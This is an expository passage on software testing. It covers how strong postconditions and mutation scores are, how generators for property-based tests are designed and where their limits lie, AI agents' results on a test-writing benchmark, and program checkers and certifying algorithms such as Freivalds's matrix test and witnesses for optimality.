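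These results are from 2023 models. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, on 420 functions from 121 real Python and Java projects. GPT-5 had the best completeness of the five models, but it wrote a set of postconditions that rejected every mutant for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java functions. Two experts, starting from a model's drafts, had produced such a set for every function in the benchmark, with an average of 3.6 postconditions in Python and 5.5 in Java. But Zhang and Zhai had excluded functions and mutants for which this proved impossible, so the benchmark can't show how often real code has such a set. GPT-5 is also no longer current, and the percentages measure how well a model writes postconditions, so they are only a lower bound on how strong postconditions for these functions can be.

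### Changing outputs instead of programs

A postcondition checks a program only through its outputs, so a tester can create wrong outputs directly by changing right answers, without writing a wrong program. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, used this approach to test specifications in two published benchmarks for verified code, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. As in the search described earlier, they check that the specification accepts an input and its intended output, then look for a different output that also passes. Random outputs rarely pass. For example, one task is to write a number in binary with `db` at each end, and a random string would almost never have that form. Feng and Sergey therefore make small changes to the right answer. For the input 0,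 the right answer is `db0db`, and by changing one character they found that the specification also accepted `db/db`.

Another task is to return the last position of `elem` in a sorted array, or -1 if it isn't there. Translated into Python, the benchmark's postcondition was

```python
if result >= 0:
    assert arr[result] == elem
    assert elem not in arr[result + 1:]
if result == -1:
    assert elem not in arr
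```

Neither condition applies if the result is -2, so a program that returns -2 for every input would satisfy the specification, and a verifier would certify it as correct. Requiring the result to lie between -1 and the last valid position fixes the specification.

The search found that 13 of the 188 specifications in the VERINA benchmark and 18 of the 104 in the CLEVER benchmark were too weak, about 10% overall. (A paper from the same group, discussed in the previous section, gives slightly different totals.) The maintainers of both benchmarks acknowledged the problems. People had written and reviewed these specifications as reference examples, and Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) had designed CLEVER to exclude specifications that allow vacuous solutions. The true share may be higher, since the search can miss wrong outputs that the postcondition accepts.

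*Spec-Harness* (2026) generates up to five altered outputs for each right answer and scores a postcondition by the share it rejects. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) has a language model write changes to the output that are meant to violate one particular property, because an arbitrary edit to the source code may not violate any of the properties.

These methods suit postconditions better than metamorphic relations. Changing the output of `difference(3, 1)` from 2 to 4 violates the swap property because `difference(1, 3)` still returns 2. But a program that returns the squared difference gives 4 for both calls and passes. A score based on changing one output at a time would miss errors that affect both runs in the same way.

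### Metamorphic Coverage

Mutation testing takes a lot of computation for large programs, because every mutant has to run on every test. Ba and colleagues propose *Metamorphic Coverage*, a measure for metamorphic relations that takes less computation and needs no mutants. For each pair of related inputs, it records which lines of code run on one input but not the other. The coverage is the share of the program's lines recorded for at least one pair.

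In `difference`, swapping two unequal numbers sends the two runs through different branches, so the swap relation covers both `return` lines. Adding a constant to both numbers never changes the branch, so the shift relation covers neither. The idea is that an error in a line that only one run executes is likely to make the two results disagree. Here it correctly predicts that the swap relation catches the mutant with the extra `+ 1` and the shift relation doesn't.

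Ba and colleagues examined 64 bugs that metamorphic testing had found in databases, a compiler and logic solvers. For 50 of them, the lines that Metamorphic Coverage picks out overlapped with the code that developers changed to fix the bug. Computing Metamorphic Coverage took about 3.5 hours of processor time on average, compared with more than 52 days for the mutation score. Metamorphic Coverage also correlated more strongly with the number of bugs than line coverage did. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers sampled different numbers of known bugs and measured the coverage of the tests that expose them, and adding tests tends to increase any kind of coverage.

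More basically, the measure depends only on which lines the runs execute, not on the relation that the test checks. If a tester replaced "the two results are equal" with "both results are numbers", Metamorphic Coverage would stay the same although the test would catch almost nothing. The measure can help testers choose pairs of inputs for a given relation, but it can't replace mutants as a measure of strength. It can also be zero for a useful test. Ba and colleagues give the example of a program that only adds 1,000 to its input. A larger input should give a larger output, and a test of that relation can expose an overflow, but the measure is zero because every run executes the same line.

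### How the score depends on the sample

A mutation score depends on both the properties and the sample of wrong programs. Endres and colleagues tested postconditions against programs with deliberate errors and against GPT-3.5's failed attempts to solve the same problems. GPT-4's correct postconditions from the simpler prompt rejected 52% of all the wrong programs on average, but only 40% of the failed attempts.

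The choice of which wrong programs to sample may sometimes change which properties look strong. In the study by Endres and colleagues, conditions on the type of the result, such as "the result is an integer", were the weakest kind, rejecting only 14% of the honest errors. Ravi and Coblenz, however, list type checks among the most effective tests at catching mutants in Python, along with tests for exceptions and for membership in a collection. The two studies classify tests differently, but the kind of error could explain much of the gap. A small edit to a Python program can easily make it crash or return nothing, while a model that misunderstands a problem usually still returns a value of the right type. Zhang and Zhai discard mutants that crash, which removes the errors that a test for exceptions catches best.

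There is some reason to trust mutants. *Teralizer* (2025) cites studies in which test suites with higher mutation scores also detected more real faults. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) evaluates mutants partly by how closely they match real bugs. But a correlation across test suites doesn't mean that a score of 90% gives a 90% chance of catching the next error, and the errors of a model in training may not resemble those of the programmers in such studies.

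Suppose a set of sound properties rejects 90 of 100 mutants. The 90 contain slips such as a wrong sign, and the other 10 contain misreadings of the task, all of which pass. Three models each write 1,000 programs, and their errors are also either slips, which the properties always reject, or misreadings, which always pass:

| | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Misreadings among the wrong | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
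|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 400 | 40 | 6% |
| Model B | 600 | 400 | 320 | 35% |
| Model C | 50 | 950 | 95 | 66% |

The mutation score is 90% in every row. Model A's errors have the same mix as the mutants, and 40 of its 640 passing programs are wrong. Model B is right just as often, but most of its errors are misreadings, so 320 of its 920 passing programs are wrong. Model C has the same mix of errors as Model A but finds the task much harder. Only 50 of its programs are correct, compared with 95 wrong ones that pass. In general, if a share $w$ of a model's programs are wrong and a share $s$ of those survive, the share of passing programs that are wrong is

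$$\frac{ws}{(1-w) + ws}.$$

A mutation score estimates $1-s$ for the mutants but does not estimate $w$. Sampling wrong programs from the model itself, as Endres and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, gives a better estimate of $s$, but only for that model at that time. Training that rewards programs that pass can change both $s$ and $w$.

The surviving programs are often more useful than the percentage. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, search for survivors instead of drawing a fixed sample. Their tool mutates a verified program, keeps the mutants that come closest to passing verification, and mutates those again. In a small example, a function adds 1 to every item in a list, and its specification requires each item of the result to be 1 more than the corresponding input item. A mutant that also deletes the last item passes because the specification doesn't require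 the two lists to have the same length.

A specification may leave some behaviour open on purpose, so not every surviving mutant reveals a mistake. Ji and Xu therefore run the project's ordinary tests on the survivors. If a mutant fails one, the programmers probably cared about the behaviour and forgot to specify it. Ji and Xu confirmed 13 gaps this way in the specification of the Diem payment network and 21 in the specification of s2n, Amazon's library for encrypted connections.

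## Properties that need rare or hard-to-generate inputs

The surviving mutants in Diem and s2n revealed gaps in the specifications. A wrong program can also survive a specification that has no gaps. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, give an example much like this one:

```python
def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]
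    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]
    return qsort(smaller) + [p] + qsort(larger)
```

The function drops duplicates of `p`, so `qsort([2, 2])` returns `[2]`. Together, the two sorting properties, ascending order and permutation, reject any wrong output, including this one. But the test can only catch the bug if it tries a list with a repeated number. If the generator draws ten numbers uniformly from all 64-bit integers, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 400 quadrillion. If it draws them uniformly from 0 to 9, the chance is 99.96%.

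A better generator or more tests can catch a bug that appears only on rare or hard-to-generate inputs. Neither helps when the properties are incomplete, because someone then has to work out what else the task requires and add properties for it.

### The chance that a test exposes a bug

Let $q$ be the probability that one random test of a given wrong program fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tests fails is

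$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

| $q$ | 200 tests | 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 39% |
| 0.000001 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

A 95% chance of detection takes about $3/q$ tests, or 3,000 for $q = 0.001$.

The value of $q$ depends on the program, the property and the generator. If the property accepts everything the program returns, $q$ is zero for every generator. If the generator can't produce an input that exposes the bug, $q$ is also zero, but another generator could raise it. $q$ can also be small but nonzero. In all three cases, the tester sees a run of passing tests.

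Hypothesis runs 100 tests per property by default. According to its documentation, this may miss uncommon bugs, and running tens of thousands of tests is reasonable for a one-off check. Its developers have seen it find new bugs in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, after several million tests. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a bug, about one in 10,000 default runs would find it.

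Most mutants are much easier to catch. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Ravi and Coblenz caught 96% of their mutants within 350 inputs. In the paper's own experiments, ten repetitions of two test suites with fresh random inputs caught the same number of mutants every time. But mutants are small edits to a program, which often break it on ordinary inputs, and a programmer who has run the code a few times has probably fixed most such errors. The errors that remain are more likely to need an unusual input to reveal them.

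### Inputs that have to match each other

Many bugs appear only when two parts of the input coincide, as in the quicksort. Hughes measured how often this happens in his search-tree tests. He drew a key and a tree independently a million times, and the key was in the tree only 20.8% of the time. That makes some of his properties inefficient, including this postcondition for `insert`:

```python
find(k2, insert(k1, v, tree)) == (v if k1 == k2 else find(k2, tree))
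```

In almost 80% of tests, `k2` isn't in the tree, and it rarely equals `k1`. Both sides then usually return no entry, so most of the testing checks that inserting one key doesn't also insert an unrelated one. Hughes changed the generator to draw keys from a smaller range, which raised the share of keys already in the tree to 55.4% and the chance that two random keys are equal from 3.3% to 9.3%.

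Larger inputs can make a bug harder to find. *Etna* includes a faulty `delete` that removes a key only if it is at the root of the tree. The property being tested is that deleting two keys gives the same result in either order. This check fails only if one key is at the root and the other moves there after the first deletion. The experiment used trees of 3 to 30 nodes, with keys between 1 and twice the number of nodes. If the test draws its two keys uniformly from the same range, the chance of a failure drops from 1 in 18 for the smallest trees to 1 in 1,800 for the largest.

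A strict precondition can make random testing nearly useless. Hughes wanted to check that `insert` gives equivalent results on two trees with the same contents but possibly different shapes. Two independent random trees almost never have the same contents, so the tool would have discarded nearly every test. Instead, he generated each pair of trees by inserting the same keys and values in two different orders.

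In *Etna*'s Haskell experiments, a hand-written generator that produced only valid inputs found the bug in all 167 combinations of a bug and a property, where success meant finding the bug within 60 seconds in each of ten trials. A generator derived automatically from the data types failed on 43 of those combinations, although the properties were the same. Part of the work of writing a good generator can be automated. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa and Garg, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the probabilities of a generator's random choices, and the tuned generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

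### Which inputs a generator can produce at all

For some preconditions, no generator can give every valid input some chance of appearing without also producing invalid ones. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* that such a generator exists exactly when the set of valid inputs is *recursively enumerable*. This means that some program answers "yes" for every valid input and for nothing else, though it may run forever on an invalid one.

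Programs that eventually halt form such a set, because one can run a program and wait. A generator can cover them like this:

```python
def random_halting_program():
    program = random_program()
    steps = random_positive_integer()
    if halts_within(program, steps):
        return program
    return "pass"
```

The generator can produce any halting program, as long as `steps` can be any positive integer. It always finishes, because it returns a program that does nothing if it hasn't succeeded within the chosen number of steps.

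No generator can produce exactly the set of programs that run forever. Given a generator for a set, a computer can recognise any member by trying every possible sequence of random bits until that member appears. If a generator existed for the programs that run forever, a computer could run this search alongside any program. Either the program would halt or the search would find it, so the computer could decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

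This limits how thoroughly anyone can test a *termination checker*, a tool that should warn about every program that might run forever. A tester needs programs that certainly do, and some are easy to generate:

```python
i = 0
while i != 19:
    i += 4
```

But every generator of such programs leaves some out, and if a bug in the checker affects only the omitted programs, $q$ is zero. Yu and colleagues point out that the test then checks a weaker property, which covers only the programs the generator can produce, and that testers should make this compromise knowingly.

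Compilers are a less extreme case. One common test compiles a program with and without optimisation and checks that both versions behave the same. The test is valid only if the program avoids operations whose effect the language leaves undefined. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C program avoids them, but the programs that do are recursively enumerable, so a generator can cover all of them. In practice, compiler testers generate restricted subsets, such as programs with only certain kinds of loop.

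### Building an input around a witness

A generator also has to be fast. The simplest method is to draw random candidates and discard the invalid ones. If a share $p$ of the candidates is valid, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The method works for 64-bit primes, since about one in 44 numbers of that size is prime. It works badly for search trees because ten different keys placed at random in a ten-node tree have a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being in the right order.

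Yu and colleagues call a generator efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input it produces. Their main example is a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as `(x or y)` and `(not x or z)`, all of which must hold. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding this, but generating satisfiable formulas is easy:

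1. Choose a value for each variable, for example `x` true, `y` false and `z` true.
2. For each clause, pick one part that is true under those values, such as `not y`.
3. Fill in the rest of the clause at random.

The chosen values are a *witness* that the formula is satisfiable, and testers call this method planting a witness. It can generate any satisfiable formula, and a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" for a formula generated this way is wrong.

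To catch the opposite error, a tester needs unsatisfiable formulas. Suppose an efficient generator covered all of them. Then the random bits that led to a particular formula would be a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, because anyone could rerun the generator on those bits and see the formula come out. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that a computer could check quickly. In the language of complexity theory, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. (Yu and colleagues' introduction says that such a generator can't exist unless P = NP, but their proof only shows that it can't exist unless NP = coNP.)

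A tester can generate some unsatisfiable formulas, such as by starting with the clauses `x` and `not x` and adding others at random. The contradiction in these formulas is obvious, so they may miss bugs that appear only when the contradiction is subtler. This limitation matters less if the solver also returns the values that it claims satisfy the formula, since a test can substitute them and check.

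Yu and colleagues prove that every efficient generator is in a sense a form of planting. An efficient generator for a set exists if and only if there is an efficient way to draw witnesses and then build random members of the set around them. The witness can be the generator's own random bits, so this requirement is less restrictive than it may seem, but planting is still a useful way to design generators. For example, to test a shortest-path program on networks where `b` is reachable from `a`, a tester can first draw a random path from `a` to `b` and then add other links.

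An input can also be easy to check but hard to generate. A *hash function* such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code. Suppose a backup program treats two files as identical whenever their codes match. If two different files have the same code, the program will store only one of them, which violates the property that restoring a file returns its original contents. Checking whether two files have the same code is quick, but a secure hash function is designed to prevent anyone from finding two different files that do, so no practical generator will produce such a pair. A tester can get around this by temporarily replacing SHA-256 with a function that has only 256 possible codes.

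A library can easily combine generators for two conditions into one for "either condition holds" by picking one of the two generators at random. Yu and colleagues show that, if secure hash functions exist, no library can efficiently do the same for "both conditions hold" in every case. So when a task puts several constraints on its inputs, somebody may have to design a generator for that particular combination by hand.

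These results concern which inputs are possible, not how likely they are. A formula that appears once in a trillion runs counts as covered, even though a test of 5,000 formulas would almost certainly miss it.

### Bugs chosen to need unusual inputs

PBT-Bench measures how well AI agents write properties and generators to expose bugs that ordinary random inputs seldom trigger. It has 100 problems from 40 Python libraries, with 365 bugs that an AI model proposed and people reviewed. The libraries still pass their own tests with the bugs in place. An agent reads the documentation and writes property-based tests. It gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes once that bug is removed.

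Jing and colleagues assigned each bug a level according to the input needed to expose it. The last column averages eight models, with and without instructions to use property-based testing:

| Level | What the test must produce | Bugs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary inputs or one special condition, such as a range of values | 87 | 66% |
| 2 | Several conditions at once | 184 | 60% |
| 3 | A sequence of calls, or several related runs | 94 | 51% |

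With the instructions, the share of bugs found ranged from 42% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jing and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8, which found 81%. Stronger models have come out since.

Jing and colleagues also classified 160 failed attempts at property-based tests. In 62%, the test never ran the code on an input that triggers the bug. Half of these tests discarded such inputs, and the other half drew values from the wrong range. One test of an HTML parser required two values to differ, but the bug appeared only when they were equal. Only about 14% of the failures came from checks that were too weak, mostly because the test used the faulty library to check that library's own output. This breakdown is rough because a fixed set of rules classified the failures. It is also weak evidence about ordinary code, since the benchmark includes only bugs that some property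 can expose.

No combination of model and instructions reliably found two of the bugs. One is in a library for two-way dictionaries, where calling `update` with another two-way dictionary replaces the existing contents instead of merging them. About 70% of random inputs trigger this bug when a test makes that call, but the agents' tests rarely did. The other is in a library that reads and writes configuration files. This bug appears only when a file splits one table into at least three sections with other tables in between, and a generator will almost never produce such a file unless somebody designs it to.

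Jing and colleagues argue that property-based testing can find a bug only under three conditions:

- The bug violates a rule about what the software should do, which for this benchmark had to be in the documentation.
- A generator can produce inputs that expose it, without simulating outside systems such as a network.
- The bug appears every time the program receives such an input.

Many bugs in real projects fail at least one of these. Jing and colleagues mention faults in how a screen is drawn, errors that depend on the state of a database or the order of network messages, and type errors that break no documented rule.

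They also dropped or redesigned problems that were too easy, meaning that two reference models each found every bug in a single attempt. The scores therefore probably understate how many ordinary bugs these models would catch. They left out the libraries' core encoding and decoding functions because round-trip properties make bugs there trivial to catch.

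## Tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find

Even the best generator is useless if the properties accept the wrong outputs it exposes. For some tasks that can't happen, because the task description is itself a complete postcondition. Factoring, for example, asks for the prime numbers whose product is `n`:

```python
def is_factorization(n, factors):
    return prod(factors) == n and all(is_prime(p) for p in factors)
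```

A test can check a program that factors a whole number n above 1 by confirming that the numbers it returns are all prime and multiply to n. Without the primality condition, a program could return `[n]` and pass. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one list of prime factors, apart from the order, so for 2,021 the check accepts only 43 and 47. Finding the factors of a large number can take months of computing, but the check takes a fraction of a second.

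Solutions to constraint problems are also easier to check than to find. A sudoku solver must keep the given digits and put each digit from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and box. To check a solution, a computer compares the given digits and goes through 27 groups of nine cells, however long the solver had to search. A route from `a` to `b` is correct if it starts at `a`, ends at `b` and uses only links that exist. Sorted output is also easier to check than to produce, although a fast sort takes little longer than the check.

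These checks work only when the program finds a solution. If a sudoku solver returns "no solution", there are no digits to check.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of checking single outputs. Their *program checker* receives a program $P$, an input $x$ and a number $k$ that sets the required confidence. It can make random choices and run $P$ on other inputs, and it must meet two conditions:

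- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x)$ is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

If $P(x)$ is right but $P$ is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Acceptance is therefore evidence only about $P(x)$, and a tester still needs a generator to find the inputs on which $P$ fails.

*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) points out that every solvable task has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the results. To exclude this checker, which is a differential test, the paper requires a checker to take much less time than solving the problem, not counting its calls to $P$, the program being checked.

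Their own checker is for computing $a^b \bmod m$, the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $m$, an operation that RSA encryption relies on. It uses the identity

$$a^b \cdot a^f \equiv a^{b+f} \pmod m.$$

The checker picks $f$ at random, runs the program with the exponents $b$, $f$ and $b+f$, and tests whether the three results fit the identity. This metamorphic relation is too weak by itself because a program that always returns 1 satisfies it. The checker therefore first tests that the program is right for most exponents, starting with 0 and 1, where the answers are 1 and $a$, and working up to larger ones. If $m$ is prime and the program is right for $f$ and $b+f$ but wrong for $b$, the identity fails. The fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew for computing the power takes a number of multiplications proportional to the number of digits in $b$, while the number the checker needs grows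 only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

### Freivalds's test

Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) has a checker that needs no further calls to the program. Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977, and McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give a short proof that it works. Let $A$ and $B$ be $n \times n$ matrices and $C$ the program's answer for $AB$. The test picks a random list $x$ of $n$ zeros and ones and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$:

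```python
def probably_product(A, B, C, trials=20):
    for _ in range(trials):
        x = random_bits(len(C))
        if times(A, times(B, x)) != times(C, x):
            return False
    return True
```

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications of numbers, while multiplying a matrix by a list of $n$ numbers takes $n^2$. One trial of the check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, so for $n = 1{,}000$ it takes 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product.

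Suppose the program gets one entry wrong:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry should be 50. With $x = (1, 1)$, $A(Bx)$ is $(41, 93)$ but $Cx$ is $(41, 94)$, so the test rejects $C$. With $x = (1, 0)$, both products are $(19, 43)$, so the test misses the error. It catches the error whenever the second number in $x$ is 1, which is half the time.

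No wrong product does better than that. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has a row $d$ with some nonzero entry $d_j$. The corresponding entry of $Dx$ is

$$d_j x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} d_i x_i.$$

With all the other random choices fixed, changing $x_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $d_j$, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most $1/2$, and twenty independent trials with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576.

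This guarantee is much stronger than the one a run of random tests usually gives. The chance that a random input exposes a bug depends on the bug and can be tiny. Here the randomness is inside the check, and the bound of one half holds for every wrong matrix, including one that somebody designed to pass. (It assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even for correct code, a difficulty that also affects the residual checks used in numerical software.)

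A check that never changes can miss the same error every time. "Casting out nines", which McConnell and colleagues trace back to al-Khwarizmi, tests a multiplication by comparing remainders after division by 9. It misses every error that is a multiple of 9, including any caused by swapping two neighbouring digits. For example, 12 × 34 is 408, but 480 also passes, so a program that always swaps those digits would pass every time. Instead, dividing by a prime chosen at random from a large enough range catches any given error with high probability.

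### Programs that return a proof with the answer

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they dislike. A program that returns only "possible" or "impossible" gives a tester very little to check. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a *witness*, and a simple checker confirms that the witness proves the answer correct for that input.

For "possible", the witness is a seating plan. For "impossible", it is a circle of guests, odd in number, in which each guest and the next dislike each other. Going around the circle, the guests would have to alternate between the tables. With an odd number of guests, the last would end up at the same table as the first, whom they dislike. In graph theory, "possible" means that the graph is *bipartite*, and the circle is an *odd cycle*. The checker takes a few lines:

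```python
def check_seating(dislikes, possible, witness):
    if possible:
        table_one = witness
        return all((a in table_one) != (b in table_one)
                   for a, b in dislikes)
    circle = witness
    pairs = zip(circle, circle[1:] + circle[:1])
    return len(circle) % 2 == 1 and all(
        (a, b) in dislikes or (b, a) in dislikes for a, b in pairs)
```

Producing the witness takes almost no extra work. The usual algorithm seats one guest at table one, seats everyone in conflict with that guest at table two, and continues alternating, recording which guest determined each person's table. If two guests who dislike each other end up at the same table, the algorithm traces the records back from both to the first guest they have in common. The two trails, joined by the conflict between the two guests, form an odd circle.

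To trust the answer, a user only has to understand why an odd circle makes the seating impossible, not the theorem that every impossible case contains one. The theorem matters to the person who writes the test because, without that guarantee, a test that demands a witness might reject a correct program that has none to return.

McConnell and colleagues describe how two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, adopted this approach. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a test for whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing, without crossings, of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The published algorithm was correct, but the code had a bug. The program already returned a way to draw the graph when it answered "planar", but it gave no evidence when it answered "non-planar". They changed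 it to return, in that case, a small part of the graph that can't be drawn without crossings. A theorem from the early twentieth century guarantees that every non-planar graph has such a part. Their first certifying version was much slower than the original, and a fast one took longer to develop.

By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also proved that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can return a witness without becoming much slower. Because it requires that proof, the result doesn't help with a program of unknown quality.

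### Valid answers and best answers

Many tasks ask for the largest, shortest or cheapest of something. A correct output must be valid, and no other valid output can be better. The first condition is often easy to check, but checking the second usually requires a witness, which is additional evidence that no better output exists.

To check that 21 is a common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a computer does two divisions. But 7 is a common divisor too, so this doesn't establish that 21 is the greatest. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm also returns two integers, here −3 and 7, such that

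$$21 = -3 \cdot 1071 + 7 \cdot 462.$$

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 divides the right-hand side, so it also divides 21 and can't be larger.

A witness also exists for shortest paths, where the tests so far relied on comparing runs, such as swapping the two ends. Along with the route from `a` to `b`, the program returns a distance `D[v]` from `a` to every point `v`. Besides checking that the route is valid, the tester requires:

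```python
D[a] == 0
all(D[v] <= D[u] + length for u, v, length in links)
route_length == D[b]
```

The second line means that no link offers a shortcut. Adding these inequalities along any route from `a` to `b` shows that the route is at least `D[b]` long. The reported route has exactly that length, so it is a shortest one.

A small change to such a check can make it accept wrong answers. McConnell and colleagues also give a version that doesn't use a route. In it, every point except the start must have an incoming link whose length, added to the distance of the point it comes from, equals the point's own distance. This works if all lengths are positive, but it can fail if some are 0. For example, if a link of length 1 leads from the start to `u`, and links of length 0 join `u` and `v` in both directions, the correct distance to both points is 1. A program that returned 0 for both would still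 pass, because 0 plus the length of the link from the other point is 0.

*Linear programs* have an especially useful kind of witness. They ask for the largest value of a weighted sum under constraints of the same form, for example:

$$\text{maximise } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 4, \quad 2x + y \le 6, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

A solver returns $x = 2$ and $y = 2$, which give a total of $3x + 2y = 10$. Substituting these values into the constraints shows that they are allowed. Adding the first two constraints gives $3x + 2y \le 10$, so no allowed values can give a higher total.

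Other problems may require multiplying the constraints by different numbers before adding them. Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the *dual* of the original, or *primal*, problem. If the primal problem is to maximise $c^T x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$, the multipliers $u \ge 0$ must satisfy $u^T A \ge c^T$. Then

$$c^T x \le u^T A x \le u^T b,$$

so a primal solution and a dual solution with the same value prove each other optimal. Such a pair exists whenever both problems have solutions. Commercial solvers use rounded arithmetic, so their two values may not match exactly. A checker can deal with this by taking the solver's list of the variables and constraints that determine the optimum and recomputing both solutions in exact fractions.

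When a user asked Mathematica 4.2 for the smallest $x$ with $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, it returned 2. Checking only that the answer satisfied both equations would have caught this error.

### When no short proof is known

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A computer can easily check that a reported trip visits every city, and add up its length. If the trip isn't the shortest, a shorter trip is a short proof of that. But nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists for every shortest trip.

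In complexity theory, *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and *coNP* is the class for which every "no" has one. If every shortest round trip had a short proof that no other trip is shorter, NP would equal coNP. The same would follow if every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Nobody has ruled out such proofs, and doing so would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly answer every question in NP. If it can, it can also find the shortest round trip quickly, and a checker could do the same.

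Particular instances often do have a proof of optimality of manageable length. McConnell and colleagues give a network of six cities, each with one road of length 1 and two of length 2. Any round trip uses two roads at each city, with a combined length of at least 3. Over six cities this adds up to at least 18, which counts each road in the trip twice, so the trip is at least 9 long. The shortest known trip has length 10. A solver divides the possible trips into those that use a certain road and those that don't, and calculates a lower bound for each group. Both bounds are 10, so the trip of length 10 is optimal. Researchers used this approach, with many more subdivisions and stronger bounds, to certify an optimal trip through 85,900 cities.

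The proof can also be extremely long, even if each step is easy to check. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, a solver can repeatedly combine two clauses into a new one until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it can combine `(x or y)` and `(x or not y)` into `x`, which contradicts a third clause, `not x`. The number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

### Outputs with nothing to inspect

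Programming contests often ask for a count, such as the number of ways to arrange the numbers from 1 to 1,000 so that no number is in its own position. That count has 2,568 digits, so contests usually ask for its remainder after division by a prime such as 1,000,000,007. Any output from 0 to 1,000,000,006 then looks equally plausible.

The remainder also destroys some useful relations. There are more such arrangements of 1,001 numbers than of 1,000, but the remainder may be smaller. Other relations survive. If $D(n)$ is the count for $n$ numbers, then

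$$D(n) \equiv (n-1)\bigl(D(n-1) + D(n-2)\bigr) \pmod{1{,}000{,}000{,}007}.$$

Together with $D(1) = 0$ and $D(2) = 1$, this formula determines every answer. However, programmers usually write the program from the same formula, so one who misremembers it will probably get both the program and the check wrong. For small $n$, a tester can list all the arrangements and count them, but that requires a second implementation.

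*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, so in principle a program could provide one even for a count like this. But the certificate would show only that a given computation produces that result, so somebody would still have to specify a computation that counts the right thing.

### Asking for more than the answer

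Some outputs with nothing to inspect come from tasks that could have asked for more. A common exercise is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the longest selection of items that increase from left to right. For

```python
[3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6]
```

the answer is 4. If the program has to return the subsequence as well, for example 3, 4, 5, 9, a tester can confirm that the length is at least 4. To show that it is no more than 4, the program can also divide the whole list into four sequences that never increase:

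```python
[3, 1, 1]    [4, 2]    [5]    [9, 6]
```

An increasing subsequence can take at most one item from each of these, so it can't have more than four items. The two parts of the output together prove the answer.

A matching division always exists, and a simple method finds it. The method goes through the list from left to right and puts each item on the first pile whose top item is at least as large, starting a new pile if there is none. When an item goes on any pile after the first, the top item of the previous pile is smaller and came earlier in the list. Following these smaller items back from the last pile to the first gives an increasing subsequence with one item from each pile.

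McConnell and colleagues do something similar for a standard textbook exercise in *dynamic programming*, a method that builds the solution to a problem from solutions to smaller ones. Suppose a room has three booking requests:

| Time | Payment |
|---|---|
| 9:00–11:00 | 3 |
| 10:00–12:00 | 5 |
| 11:00–13:00 | 3 |

The best choice is to accept the first and last bookings, for a total of 6. As a witness, the program puts a price of 3 on each of the moments 10:30 and 11:30. No booking pays more than the total price of the moments it covers. Bookings that don't overlap can't cover the same moment, so no valid choice can earn more than the sum of all the prices, which is 6.

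The same approach works for several yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Witness for "yes" | Witness for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a word occur in a text? | Its position | For each possible position, a letter that doesn't match |
| Is a number in a sorted array? | Its position | The two neighbouring items it falls between |
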